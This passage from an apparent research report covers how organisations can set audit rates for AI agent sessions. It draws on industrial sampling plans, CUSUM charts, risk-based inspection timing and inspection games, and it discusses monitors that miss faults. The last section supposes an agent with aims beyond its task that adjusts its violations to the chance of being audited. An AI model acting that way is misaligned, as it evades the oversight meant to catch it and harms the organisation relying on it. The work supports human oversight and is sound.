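Backlogs also make the minimum less effective. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* multiplies the chance that a case is sampled by the chance that someone examines it in time and the chance that they recognise it. Suppose the bank can reverse a mistaken payment within one week, but reviewers examine each month's sample all at the end of the month. Only about a quarter of the audits then happen in time, and the chance of catching a particular bad payment while it can still be reversed falls from 0.28% to 0.07%.

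The floor also depends on the hit rate. GAO reports that the IRS's estimate of underreporting by individuals rose by about 92% when the IRS allowed for what its examiners miss. IRS officials call that adjustment uncertain, but if it is right, the examiners had found only about half of the underreported amount. At a hit rate of 50%, the example organisation would need 77 random audits a week instead of 55.

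Since the formula depends only on the number of audits multiplied by the hit rate, it can be better to do more audits less thoroughly. Mastin and colleagues compared inspecting shrubs by eye, at £10 each, with a £16 strip test that detects infection 11 days earlier. The test identified 53% of infected samples and the inspectors 65%, so detecting infection equally early with the test cost 1.9 times as much. In the example, if a 15-minute audit had a hit rate of 50%, reviewers could do 160 in the time that 80 take now, and the average wait would fall from 18 weeks to 12.5. But if short audits always miss a certain kind of problem, doing more of them won't help find it.

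### When a handful of audits is enough

Far smaller samples can work when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes checking whether people at AI companies still understand research that AI has largely carried out. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. They must explain the work without help from AI, as in a thesis defence. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution until they have closed the gap in their understanding.

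The auditors would have a limited number of audits and wide discretion over how to use them. They might choose a contribution because it is important or new, because a team has not had an audit lately, or because, judging from the records, nobody appears to have reviewed the work closely. Bodkin and colleagues also want some of the audits to be random or spread across teams by stratified sampling. Auditors could not skip these sampled audits after a first look, as they could with other candidates. Results from sampled and risk-based audits would appear separately, which avoids the mistake of pooling clean flagged audits with clean random ones.

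Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to include at least one failure, assuming failures are independent. The last row below shows the same calculation for the example deployment.

| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance of detection | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.1%, with a 70% hit rate | 990 | 3,289 | 6,577 |

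Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest burden, and a 25% failure rate is plausible for the threat Bodkin and colleagues consider, a company-wide loss of understanding. Nobody has yet tried the scheme at a leading AI company, so the real rate is unknown. Serious problems in agents' sessions are probably far rarer, so an organisation that did only 17 audits a quarter would learn almost nothing about them. The 6,577 audits in the last row would take 82 weeks at 80 random audits a week.

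For lower failure rates, Bodkin and colleagues recommend relying more on signs of risk. This helps with problems whose signs auditors know to look for. Auditing high-stakes actions is useful even without such signs, because an action's stakes don't depend on whether it looked suspicious.

### Auditing irreversible actions at a higher rate

Few agent actions are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and the sample covered only customers who use Anthropic's models through its API. A session can contain many tool calls, so the share of sessions with at least one irreversible action is probably higher.

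Suppose 2% of unflagged sessions in the example deployment are irreversible, or 400 a week. A simple random draw of 80 sessions would include only 1.6 of them on average. With stratified sampling, which divides the sessions into groups and draws at random within each, the organisation could audit 25 irreversible sessions and 55 ordinary ones. The figures in the table are calculated assuming a hit rate of 70%, a fault that spoils 4 irreversible sessions a week and another that spoils 20 ordinary ones.

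| | Audits a week | Average wait for a finding | Bad sessions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, simple draw | 1.6 | 89 weeks | 357 |
| Irreversible, stratified | 25 | 6 weeks | 23 |
| Ordinary, simple draw | 78.4 | 18 weeks | 360 |
| Ordinary, stratified | 55 | 26 weeks | 510 |

For the same 40 reviewer-hours, the wait for the more dangerous fault falls from 89 weeks to 6, but the wait for the ordinary one rises from 18 weeks to 26. After a quiet half-year, the 95% upper bound on bad irreversible sessions would be about 3 a week, versus about 40 under the simple draw.

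The organisation can still estimate the overall problem rate from unequal samples if it weights the results. It audits one irreversible session in 16, so a finding there represents 16 sessions, while a finding among the ordinary sessions represents about 354. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives two conditions for such estimates to be right on average: every session must have a known chance of selection above zero, and the evaluator must fix these chances before the audits begin. A reviewer who swaps a dull session for a more interesting one violates these conditions. When they are met, the estimate is right on average even if a model used to predict the results of unaudited sessions is wrong.

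Neyman allocation, the standard statistical rule for dividing a sample among strata, gives each stratum a number of audits proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. With the fault rates above, it would assign only 5 of the 80 audits to irreversible sessions, because it is designed to estimate the total number of bad sessions as precisely as possible and counts them all as equally harmful. If the organisation counts one bad irreversible session as seven bad ordinary ones, the rule assigns 25.

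But the rule is hard to apply after a quiet period. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which tests ways to divide human checks of AI answers, calls its version of the rule an "oracle" because it uses variation that nobody would know in advance. When no audit has found anything, the observed variation is zero in every stratum, so the organisation has to rely on its judgement of the stakes. The paper's method also puts at least one audit in every stratum, which is a sensible precaution here.

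Reviewers could also use the monitor's scores to choose sessions, picking unflagged ones more often the closer they came to being flagged. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that this kind of sampling is efficient for rare defects when the scores are reliable, but can give very unstable estimates when they are not. It therefore combines the scores with strata. A monitor may also give a low score to a problem it fails to recognise, and sampling by score would then move audits away from the sessions that random audits are meant to cover.

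Audits of irreversible sessions may also take longer. If each took an hour instead of half an hour, the 25 audits would take as long as 50 ordinary ones. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents software for choosing which AI outputs people should check, recommends setting the budget in money when the costs of automated and human checks are known.

### What to cut first

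Suppose the organisation has adopted the stratified draw and must cut 15 reviewer-hours, or 30 audits, a week. Cutting all 30 from the ordinary random audits would leave 25 of those a week and raise the average wait for the ordinary fault from 26 weeks to 57.

Cutting audits of flagged sessions would lose less detection than cutting audits of unflagged ones. Each week, the organisation could audit a random half of the 60 flagged sessions that the monitor ranks as least suspicious. A bad session in that group would still have a 35% chance of leading to a finding, more than 150 times the chance for a bad session that the monitor didn't flag. A long record without findings also supports this cut better. After half a year of clean audits on those 60 sessions a week, the upper bound for that group is less than one bad session a week, while the bound for unflagged sessions is still in the dozens.

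A reasonable objection to leaving any flagged session unread is that, if it turns out to have caused harm, the organisation will have ignored a warning. The organisation can limit this risk by reading every flagged session that includes an irreversible action and sampling only from the rest. If it samples at random instead of dropping the lowest-ranked sessions, it will still notice if that group gets worse. Where many flags come from the same harmless pattern, correcting the monitor is better than sampling its false alarms.

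The organisation cuts random audits next, but only down to the floor. It has already settled on 55 ordinary audits a week. Suppose it also accepts an average of 30 bad irreversible sessions before an audit first finds one, which requires 20 audits of irreversible sessions a week. The full floor is then 75, so it can cut only 5 of its present 80 random audits. Thirty bad sessions would be far too many if each one meant losing a database, but harm of that kind calls for blocking the action itself.

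To go below 75 audits, the organisation has to change something else as well. It could withdraw some of the agents' permissions. If only 200 sessions a week included irreversible actions, 10 audits would give the same protection as 20 do now. It could also accept a longer delay, but then it should state the new figure. For example, reducing the ordinary audits from 55 to 40 would lengthen the average delay from 26 weeks to 36, and about 700 bad sessions would take place in those 36 weeks.

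## Rules for lowering and raising the audit rate

The audit floor sets the minimum audit rate, but the organisation still has to decide when to lower or raise the rate above that floor. If it decides afresh each month, a long quiet period will push every decision towards less auditing. Manufacturers faced this problem in the 1940s and began to use switching rules, which state in advance which results allow a lower inspection rate and which events end it.

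### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge of the Bell Telephone system published a plan, known as CSP-1, for goods that leave a production line one at a time. Shankar and Mohapatra (1994), in *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan*, set out its four steps:

1. Inspect every unit until i units in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the units, chosen without bias.
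3. If an inspected unit is defective, go back to inspecting every unit until i in a row are clean again.
4. Repair or replace every defective unit found.

Let p be the share of defective units and q = 1 − p, so that q^i is the chance that i units in a row are clean. A phase of full inspection lasts (1 − q^i)/(p × q^i) units on average, and a phase of sampling lasts 1/(f × p) units. Combining the two gives the average fraction of units inspected:

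F = f / (f + (1 − f) × q^i)

As p rises, clean runs become rarer, so the plan is in full inspection more of the time and F rises without anyone having to argue for it. One plan in Shankar and Mohapatra's tables, with i = 48 and f = 1.23%, keeps the average share of defective units that get through at or below 5%, whatever the incoming share.

| Defective units coming in | Chance that 48 in a row are clean | Average share inspected | Defective units going out |
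|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 9% | 13% | 4.4% |
| 7% | 3% | 29% | 5.0% |
| 12% | 0.2% | 85% | 1.8% |

Outgoing quality is worst when about 7% of units are defective. Above that rate, inspectors check so many units that they remove most of the defects.

Dodge assumed that production was in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman define this in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant probability of a defect, with each unit independent of the others. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still limits the average share of defects without that assumption, though the limit is different.

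Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, describes plans by Wald and Wolfowitz that keep their promised average defect rate however production behaves. But Girshick points out that defects could still be bunched together, so that some stretches of output would be very bad while the long-run average held. An update to an AI model can bunch problems in the same way, because every session after it runs on the changed model.

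### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

Inspectors of goods often accept or reject a whole lot after checking a sample from it. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) has rules for moving between three levels of inspection, and it covers records and administrative procedures as well as goods. The international standard ISO 2859-1 descends from the same line of military standards (Vandenbemden, 2026, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*). The table gives the ISO conditions for switching levels, as stated in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* and Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*, the documentation for testing software.

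| Switch | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 lots rejected out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | 5 lots in a row accepted |
| Normal to reduced | A switching score of at least 30, steady production and approval by the responsible authority |
| Reduced to normal | 1 lot rejected, or irregular production, or another good reason |
| Tightened to discontinued | 5 lots rejected while on tightened inspection |

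In the simplest plans, each accepted lot adds 2 to the switching score, and a rejected lot resets it to zero. A supplier qualifies for reduced inspection when the score reaches 30, which takes 15 accepted lots in a row, and loses it with one rejection. Under the 1989 military standard, ten accepted lots could be enough if their samples also contained few defects in total.

The Department of Defense's rules end reduced inspection when production becomes irregular or delayed, even if there are no defects. This is probably the most useful rule to copy for an audit budget, where a new model, a new tool or a new type of task would count as irregular production. The third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is meant for a series of lots from one producer using one process, and inspectors must apply it separately to each process. By that rule, a new model would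 count as a new process and start again at normal inspection.

The 2026 edition also adds a skip-lot stage, which lets some randomly chosen lots go uninspected after consistently good results, but the producer and the product must first qualify. Vandenbemden notes that the revised rules also apply to internal suppliers, which pass work from one process to another inside an organisation. The military standard MIL-STD-1916, as reproduced by eMilSpec, requires steady production and a satisfactory quality system, as well as a long clean run, before inspection can be reduced.

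Setting the numbers in the rules takes more care than setting the conditions. Suppose the example organisation treats each week's 80 random audits as a lot and each week without a finding as an acceptance. If the monitor is missing 20 bad sessions a week, the audits still have a 57% chance of finding nothing for ten weeks in a row, and a 43% chance for 15 weeks. Copying the ISO trigger would often lower the audit rate for a deployment with a serious fault. To bring the chance below 5%, the rule would have to require about 4,280 clean audits, which would take 54 weeks. An organisation that updates its model twice a year and restarts the count each time would never qualify at 80 audits a week.

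### When nobody can inspect everything

Dodge's plan requires inspecting every unit for a while. Suppose the example organisation adopted it with the present 80 random audits a week as its sampling phase (f = 0.4%), and required 3,000 consecutive clean sessions before sampling could resume. With perfect reviewers, 3,000 clean sessions lower the upper bound to 0.1%. If one session in 1,000 is bad, a phase of full inspection lasts about 19,000 sessions on average, or roughly 9,600 reviewer-hours, and each later finding starts another such phase. Over time, people would audit 7.5% of all sessions, almost 19 times the present random share.

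Even that average would be a poor guide to any particular year, because one round of full inspection and sampling would take more than 13 weeks, and a year would contain only about four. Mayureesawan simulated production lines of different lengths and found that Dodge's formulas were very good approximations once a line had produced 2,000 units. But the lowest defect rate in those simulations was 0.5%, five times the rate here, and the formulas need longer runs to be accurate when defects are rarer.

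Factories also found full inspection hard to sustain. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Laboratories, describes ways to limit the work that Dodge's plan can require. Girshick suggested two sampling rates, one strict and one reduced, for production whose quality alternates between good and bad. In the example deployment, the strict rate could be 160 random audits a week, which would take 80 reviewer-hours instead of 40.

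After a finding, reviewers should also look more closely at similar sessions. Girshick describes a plan that the US Bureau of the Census used to check clerks who coded forms and punched cards. When errors turned up too quickly, inspectors checked every item for a limited number of items, then returned to sampling. The example organisation could likewise audit every session that used the same tool or instructions as the bad one. Auditing all 400 irreversible sessions in a week would take 200 reviewer-hours, which the organisation could manage for a week or two with borrowed staff. An automated search can cover the rest of the record, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts did, but only for the kind of problem that people already know about.

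The organisation can't copy the fourth step. Dodge's plan limits the share of defective units that go out because inspectors replace any they find. An audit usually takes place after the agent has acted, and nobody can replace a payment to the wrong account with a good one. The organisation can still use Dodge's schedule, but it won't guarantee the same limit on defects. If findings continue at the strict rate, the organisation should consider the last switch in the ISO table, which is to stop relying on samples and suspend that type of work until someone has corrected the cause.

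### Detecting a change from the findings

CSP-1 reacts to each defect separately. Hryniewicz explains in a review of such plans that CSP-1 aims to lower the share of defective items that go out, and proposes adding alarms for a process that is getting worse. Statisticians have developed charts for this that combine results over time to show whether a rate has changed.

Counting the findings in each week or month works badly when problems are rare. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the example of a hospital with seven patients and a normal failure rate of 1.25%, which would have no failures 92% of the time, and 84% of the time if the odds of failure doubled. In the example deployment, a week of random audits has a 94.6% chance of finding nothing even when 20 sessions a week are bad. Fallahnezhad and Golbafian make the same point about factories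 with very few defects, where standard charts miss small or moderate changes.

A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence from every audit. The analyst chooses a normal rate of findings per audit, θ0, and a higher rate worth detecting, θ1. The score starts at zero and changes after each audit:

after a finding, add ln(θ1/θ0)

after a clean audit, add ln((1 − θ1)/(1 − θ0)), which is slightly negative

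The score cannot fall below zero, and the chart gives an alarm if the score goes above a chosen limit. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains how to choose the limit when using these charts for surgeons' results. A high limit means few false alarms but slow detection, and a low limit means the reverse.

Suppose the example organisation regards 2 bad sessions a week as normal and wants to detect a rise to 20. At a 70% hit rate, θ0 is 0.00007 and θ1 is 0.0007. Each finding then adds 2.3 to the score, and a week of 80 random audits with no findings subtracts 0.05.

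| Alarm limit | What sets off the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect 20 bad sessions a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any single finding | 3.4 years | 18 weeks |
| 4 | Two findings within 12 weeks, or a slower series of several | About 47 years | About 11 months |

Waiting for a second finding makes false alarms very rare but adds more than half a year to the detection time. For serious problems in unflagged sessions, it is better to treat every finding as an alarm, and the CUSUM chart then adds little to a simple rule. The chart is more useful where findings are frequent. If one flagged session in 50 is normally bad and that share doubles, a chart with a limit of 4 that tracks the 120 flagged sessions audited each week would give an alarm in about five weeks on average.

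Keeping the score from going below zero matters a great deal after a quiet period. Girshick warned that in a sampling plan without this limit, a long stretch with few defects could move the running total so far from the alarm line that a large amount of bad material would pass before anyone noticed. In the example, without the limit, 52 clean weeks would lower the score to −2.6. The first finding would raise it only to −0.3, so the chart would show nothing unusual. A manager who responds to a finding by pointing to the good year before it is making the same mistake informally.

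Another approach is to chart the number of clean items between defects. Fallahnezhad and Golbafian trace this chart, known as the cumulative count of conforming items, to the statistician Calvin. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) explains that analysts turned to charts of the time between events because conventional charts can be inadequate for rare but critical events. At the normal rate of 2 bad sessions a week, the example organisation would find one in about every 14,300 random audits. Only one gap in twenty between findings would be shorter than about 730 audits, or nine weeks, so a second finding within nine weeks of the first is reason to suspect that the rate has risen.

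All these charts need a normal rate to compare against. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) lists a known normal rate as one of the features that detecting fraud in online ratings shares with monitoring surgeons. Hospitals can take this rate from years of records. An organisation that has never had a finding has no such record, so its figure of 2 bad sessions a week is an assumption, and its alarm limits are only as reliable as that assumption.

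An alarm also doesn't show why the recorded rate has changed. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* tracked newborns with low Apgar scores, a quick rating of a baby's condition at birth. The chart gave alarms in a year with 27 cases, ten more than expected at the normal rate of 0.44%. The paper advises investigators to check first that the data are accurate. In an audit programme, the recorded rate could rise without any change in the agents if reviewers began to classify more problems as serious, or if a training course made them better at noticing problems that were there all along.

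### Why the chart can't show that detection has weakened

The number of findings depends on both the problem rate and the hit rate, so a chart of findings cannot show which one changed. Suppose 2% of flagged sessions are bad and the hit rate falls from 70% to 50%. The 120 weekly flagged audits would then produce 1.2 findings a week instead of 1.7. Findings would fall by the same amount if the hit rate stayed at 70% and the share of bad flagged sessions dropped to 1.4%. A two-sided CUSUM, which has a second score for improvement, would eventually signal that the agents were behaving better when the reviewers were in fact missing more problems.

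During a quiet period, the score is already zero, so it can't fall if reviewers go from noticing seven in ten serious problems to noticing none. If detection weakens while problems become more common, the two effects can cancel out. For example, reviewers who catch 70% of 20 bad sessions a week produce 14 findings, the same number as reviewers who catch 50% of 28.

Inspection errors affect the chart of clean items too, since a missed defect joins two gaps between defects into one longer gap. *Optimal control limits for cumulative count of conforming charts* finds that these errors can significantly change how the chart should be read and its limits set. It also reports that, even after allowing for these errors, the average time to an alarm at first gets longer when a process starts to deteriorate. This can happen on charts that give an alarm for unusually long gaps as well as short ones,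 because a slight deterioration makes long gaps rarer before it makes short ones common.

The hit rate therefore has to be measured separately. In factories, this can be done with what an ASTM standard for continuous sampling calls "checking inspection", which means reinspecting a sample of fully inspected units to find out how effective the screening crew is. The sampling rate must be at least f, the rate for ordinary production. For AI agents, a second reviewer could repeat some audits without seeing the first result, but when serious problems are rare, this would show almost nothing about whether reviewers can spot them. Seeded cases avoid this difficulty because each is known in advance to contain a problem. A switching rule should raise the audit rate or give reviewers more training if the hit rate on seeded cases falls, even if audits are still finding no real problems.

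### Timing inspections by accumulated risk

Charts and switching rules change the audit rate only after results come in. Other industries also schedule inspections according to what may have gone wrong since the last one. Until 2012, US law required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to inspect drug factories at least once every two years. The agency struggled to do so with its limited resources, and Congress removed the fixed interval. Since 2005, the FDA has used a model that ranks factories by risk, partly based on the time since the last inspection.

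Kosmas and Ergun (2023), in *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities*, model the timing for a single factory. The FDA cannot see the factory's condition between inspections, only whether it is still operating. In each period, the FDA gains a reward if the factory operates, suffers a large penalty if production fails, and suffers a smaller one if the factory closes unexpectedly for maintenance. Inspecting also has a downside, because strict enforcement can itself push a factory to close. Kosmas and Ergun prove that the whole schedule reduces to comparing, in each period, inspecting now with waiting one more period. They also find that the best time to inspect becomes more sensitive to the size of the penalty as the time since the last inspection grows. Their model keeps a maximum interval between inspections, although the law no longer sets one.

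Engineers treat ageing structures in a similar way. *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) describes a simple rule of inspecting whenever the estimated reliability falls below a threshold, then repairing any defects. The estimate falls between inspections because corrosion and fatigue continue unseen. The paper's own method also recalculates the plan after each new result. If the model of deterioration is right, the new plan cannot have a higher expected cost than the old one, because keeping the old plan is always an option. The paper notes that fixed schedules that ignore the system's condition are typical for less crucial parts, such as air filters.

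The example organisation can apply the threshold rule to F, the probability that a fault affecting 1 session in 1,000 is absent, which 80 random audits a week kept at about 82%. Without audits, F falls each week by a factor of 1 − c, where c is the weekly chance that the fault arrives. The time until F reaches a threshold is therefore

weeks = ln(F now / threshold) / −ln(1 − c)

With a threshold of 75%, the organisation could wait about nine weeks if c is 1%, 18 weeks if it is 0.5%, and a little over four weeks if it is 2%. In a structure that deteriorates faster as it ages, c rises over time, so each interval is shorter than the one before. With AI agents, c is more likely to jump. An update with a 10% chance of introducing the fault would lower F from 82% to 74% in a day, and the rule would require audits immediately.

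Timing audits by risk doesn't save much work. Raising F from 75% back to 82% takes about 600 clean random audits, which every nine weeks comes to about 67 a week, compared with 80 now. The advantage is that more of the audits happen in the weeks when a new fault is most likely. But any value of c for AI agents is still a guess, whereas engineers and regulators can use decades of records to estimate how quickly steel frames and drug factories deteriorate.

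### An update in week 53

The table shows the effect of mistiming a change to the audit rate in the example deployment. Suppose the first 52 weeks pass without incidents. In week 53, a model update starts to cause 20 bad sessions a week, and the monitor flags none of them. The organisation might keep its random audits at 80 a week, halve them because the year passed without incidents, or double them for the first 13 weeks after the update because the model has changed. Audits of flagged sessions take 60 reviewer-hours a week under each policy, so the table leaves them out.

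| Random audits from week 53 | Reviewer-hours over 26 weeks | Chance of a finding within 13 weeks | Chance within 26 weeks | Average wait | Bad sessions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 a week | 1,040 | 52% | 77% | 18 weeks | 357 |
| 40 a week | 520 | 31% | 52% | 36 weeks | 714 |
| 40 a week, hit rate down to 50% | 520 | 23% | 41% | 50 weeks | 1,000 |
| 160 a week for 13 weeks, then 80 | 1,560 | 77% | 89% | 11 weeks | 220 |

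Halving the audits saves 520 reviewer-hours and lowers the chance of a finding within half a year from 77% to 52%. If reviewers also get worse at noticing problems, the chance falls to 41%. The budget would show the saved hours but not this further drop, because worse reviewing doesn't change the number of hours or audits.

Doubling the audits for 13 weeks takes an extra 520 hours and raises the chance of a finding by week 26 to 89%. That is a smaller change than halving causes, because each further audit is less likely to make the first finding. Research that Kosmas and Ergun cite found similar diminishing returns at drug factories, where more frequent inspection reduced recalls most at plants that the FDA had inspected less than once every two years. But doubling has most of its effect early, giving a 77% chance of a finding by week 13, which the constant rate reaches only by week 26.

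Whether the extra 520 hours are worthwhile also depends on how many updates are faulty. If only one update in ten introduces a fault like this, the organisation spends 5,200 hours on ten rounds of extra audits for each fault it finds sooner. Finding the fault sooner avoids about 137 bad sessions on average, which works out to 38 reviewer-hours per session avoided. That is a lot of time to spend preventing an hour of rework, but not much to prevent a wrong payment that the bank cannot recover.

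The organisation could offset the extra audits by doing fewer in the rest of the year. With one update a year, 13 weeks at 160 random audits a week and 39 weeks at the floor of 55 come to 4,225 audits, slightly more than the current 4,160. The chance of finding the week-53 fault within 26 weeks would be 86%. But the chance would fall from 77% to 63% for a fault that arrived later in the year, for instance through a new tool that nobody reported to the audit team.

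Moving to the floor after 13 weeks has a weakness, though. The organisation would have done 2,080 audits since the update, and there would still be a 23% chance that they had all missed the fault. Bringing this chance down to 5% takes 4,280 clean audits, so the organisation would have to keep doing 160 a week until about 27 weeks after the update. Reaching that total at the present rate would take twice as long, so an organisation has to audit more at first if it wants to reduce its audits sooner.

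The industrial rules would have prevented the halved audit rate in this case. The stricter trigger required 54 weeks of clean audits on the same model, and the model changed two weeks too early. Even if the organisation had already reduced its audits, the model update would have counted as irregular production and restored the normal rate in week 53, before the first bad session.

### When a cut is sound

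Cutting random audits from 80 a week to the floor of 55 saves 12.5 reviewer-hours a week, or 650 a year. It also raises the average time to find a fault from 18 weeks to 26, if the fault affects 20 sessions a week. The cut can be reasonable, but a clean record supports it only under certain assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

The process must be stable, meaning that the model, its instructions, its tools and its mix of tasks are essentially the same as when the clean run began, and the organisation expects them to stay that way. The people who deploy updates have to tell the audit team before each one, or the rule that restores the normal rate will take effect too late.

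Problems must also be visible in the material that reviewers examine. If an agent can do harm that leaves no sign in the session record, neither 55 audits nor 80 will find it, and the clean run is no evidence about that harm. A good test is to check whether a reviewer with only the session record could have recognised each past incident.

The organisation must have a recent measurement of its reviewers' hit rate before it cuts audits. All the calculations for the cut use 70%. At 50%, the average wait with 55 random audits a week would be 36 weeks instead of 26, as long as if the organisation halved its present audits with reviewers at 70%. The hit rate may fall during the quiet period, so the organisation should test its reviewers again before and after a cut.

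Finally, the behaviour of the agents and of the people who instruct them must not depend on the audit rate. A steel frame corrodes at the same speed whether or not an engineer plans to visit. But a factory manager who knows the next inspection is two years away may put off maintenance, so clean results from a period of frequent inspections do not show what will happen once inspections become rare.

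## Audit schedules when the audited system can respond

The calculations so far assume that audits do not change how many problems there are, which is wrong if someone can respond to the audits. A team that is rarely audited might give its agents wider permissions than the rules allow to speed up its work. A contractor that supplies agents might skip a safety test. An agent might also respond if it has aims beyond its task and some idea of how likely an audit is. Research on inspection deals mostly with people and firms, so its results apply fairly well to the team and the contractor, but to the agent only under further assumptions.

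### Why neither side has a fixed best move

An inspection game has an inspector, who has to spend effort to check, and an inspectee, who gains from breaking a rule if nobody checks. If the inspector always checks, the inspectee complies, and the inspector would do better to save the effort. If the inspector never checks, the inspectee breaks the rule, and checking becomes worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, but a pair of mixed strategies can be, where each side chooses at random with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

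Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, use a simple version in which a violation brings a gain and detection brings a penalty. Violating is worthwhile if the chance of detection is lower than the gain divided by the penalty. For the inspector, an inspection that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50 if there is a violation is worth making only if the chance of a violation is above 2%. In equilibrium, violations therefore happen 2% of the time.

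A heavier penalty therefore doesn't reduce violations when the inspector decides afresh each time whether to check. It lets the inspector check less often with the same deterrent effect, so the inspector does, and violations stay at 2%.

The table applies the inspectee's comparison to violations in the example deployment that the monitor does not flag, at a hit rate of 70%.

| Sessions | Random audits a week | Chance of detection | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
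|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 80 | 0.28% | 357 |
| 400 irreversible | 25 | 4.4% | 23 |
| 400 irreversible | 20 | 3.5% | 29 |
| 400 irreversible | 12.5 | 2.2% | 46 |

Random audits spread over all sessions do little to deter an isolated violation, but they can deter repeated violations. If a team breaks the same rule in 500 sessions a week, the 80 audits have about a 75% chance of revealing it within a week.

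### Few inspections over many periods

Inspectors often have a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) generalises Dresher's game of this kind, which has m inspections and n periods. In Dresher's basic version, the inspectee plans one violation and can count the inspector's visits. If the violation happens in a period without an inspection, the inspectee gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If it happens in a period with an inspection, the inspectee incurs a penalty b and the game ends.

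Let V(n, m) be the inspectee's expected gain with n periods and m inspections left, and let p be the chance that the inspector inspects now. Complying now and violating now are worth, respectively:

p × V(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p) × V(n − 1, m)

(1 − p) − p × b

The inspector chooses p to make the two equal, so the inspectee gains nothing by choosing when to violate. The calculation works backwards from two cases. With no inspections left, the inspectee can violate safely, so V(n, 0) = 1. With an inspection for every remaining period, the inspectee complies, so V = 0.

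The general solution uses C(n, i), the number of ways to choose i periods out of n:

s(n, m) = the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m

V(n, m) = C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m)

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

With four periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain (so b = 1), s(4, 1) = 1 + 4 = 5, V(4, 1) = 3/5 and p = 1/5. The table shows how the game continues until the inspector uses the inspection.

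| Period | Chance of inspecting now | Chance, seen from the start, that the inspection falls here | Inspectee's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Certain | 2/5 | 0 |

An inspectee who violates at once succeeds with probability 4/5 and pays the penalty with probability 1/5, for an expected gain of 3/5. An inspectee who waits until after the inspection to violate succeeds if the inspection comes in the first three periods, which also has probability 3/5. Waiting would have succeeded with probability 3/4 if the inspector had given each period an equal chance of 1/4, and the extra weight on the last period removes that advantage.

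The inspectee also randomizes. Until the inspection happens, it violates with probability 1/5 in the first period, 1/4 in the second and 1/3 in the third. A second inspection would lower the inspectee's expected gain from 0.6 to about 0.27, and a third to about 0.07.

In the general version, the inspectee can violate several times, with a different reward each time. Von Stengel gives the example of someone stealing nuclear material in stages, where the theft that completes a bomb is the most valuable. If each penalty is proportional to the reward at stake, the inspector's probabilities don't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or has already carried out. The inspector can therefore follow the best schedule without knowing whether a violation occurred in the periods without an inspection. Someone setting an audit budget after a year without incidents also doesn't know whether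 violations went undetected, and in this game at least, they don't need to guess in order to choose the right schedule.

In the game, an inspection always reveals a violation in the same period. If it revealed one only 70% of the time, the probabilities would have to change.

### An inspector who can commit in advance

In the game above, one side's gain is the other's loss. Maschler (1966) pointed out that this isn't realistic when the inspector catches a violation, because both sides would have preferred compliance. For the inspector, a violation means that inspections have failed to deter. Maschler also asked what happens if the inspector can announce the inspection probabilities and then use them to decide at random whether to inspect.

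von Stengel shows that the inspector should announce the same probabilities as before, but that the inspectee now complies for as long as any inspections remain. At those probabilities the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating, and the inspector could make compliance strictly better by raising them very slightly. Without commitment, full compliance could not last. An inspector who expected it would see no point in inspecting, and the inspectee would know that.

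Suppose that the inspector loses half as much by catching a violation as by missing one. With four periods, one inspection and b = 1, the inspector's expected loss is 3/3.5 (about 0.86) without commitment to an announced plan and 3/5 (0.60) with it. The inspectee's expected gain is 0.60 in both cases. Since the number of inspections is also the same, the whole improvement comes from the inspectee's belief that the inspector will carry out the plan.

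The remaining loss of 0.60 all comes after the inspector has used the only inspection, when the inspectee can violate without being caught. A fixed number of audits per quarter has the same weakness if people can tell when the audits have run out, but a weekly rate avoids it.

A commitment to auditing is hardest to keep when the audits work, because audits that deter everyone find nothing, and a manager who reviews the budget each quarter sees only the expense. A minimum level of auditing can deter people only if they expect it to continue after a year without incidents.

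### What waiting is worth

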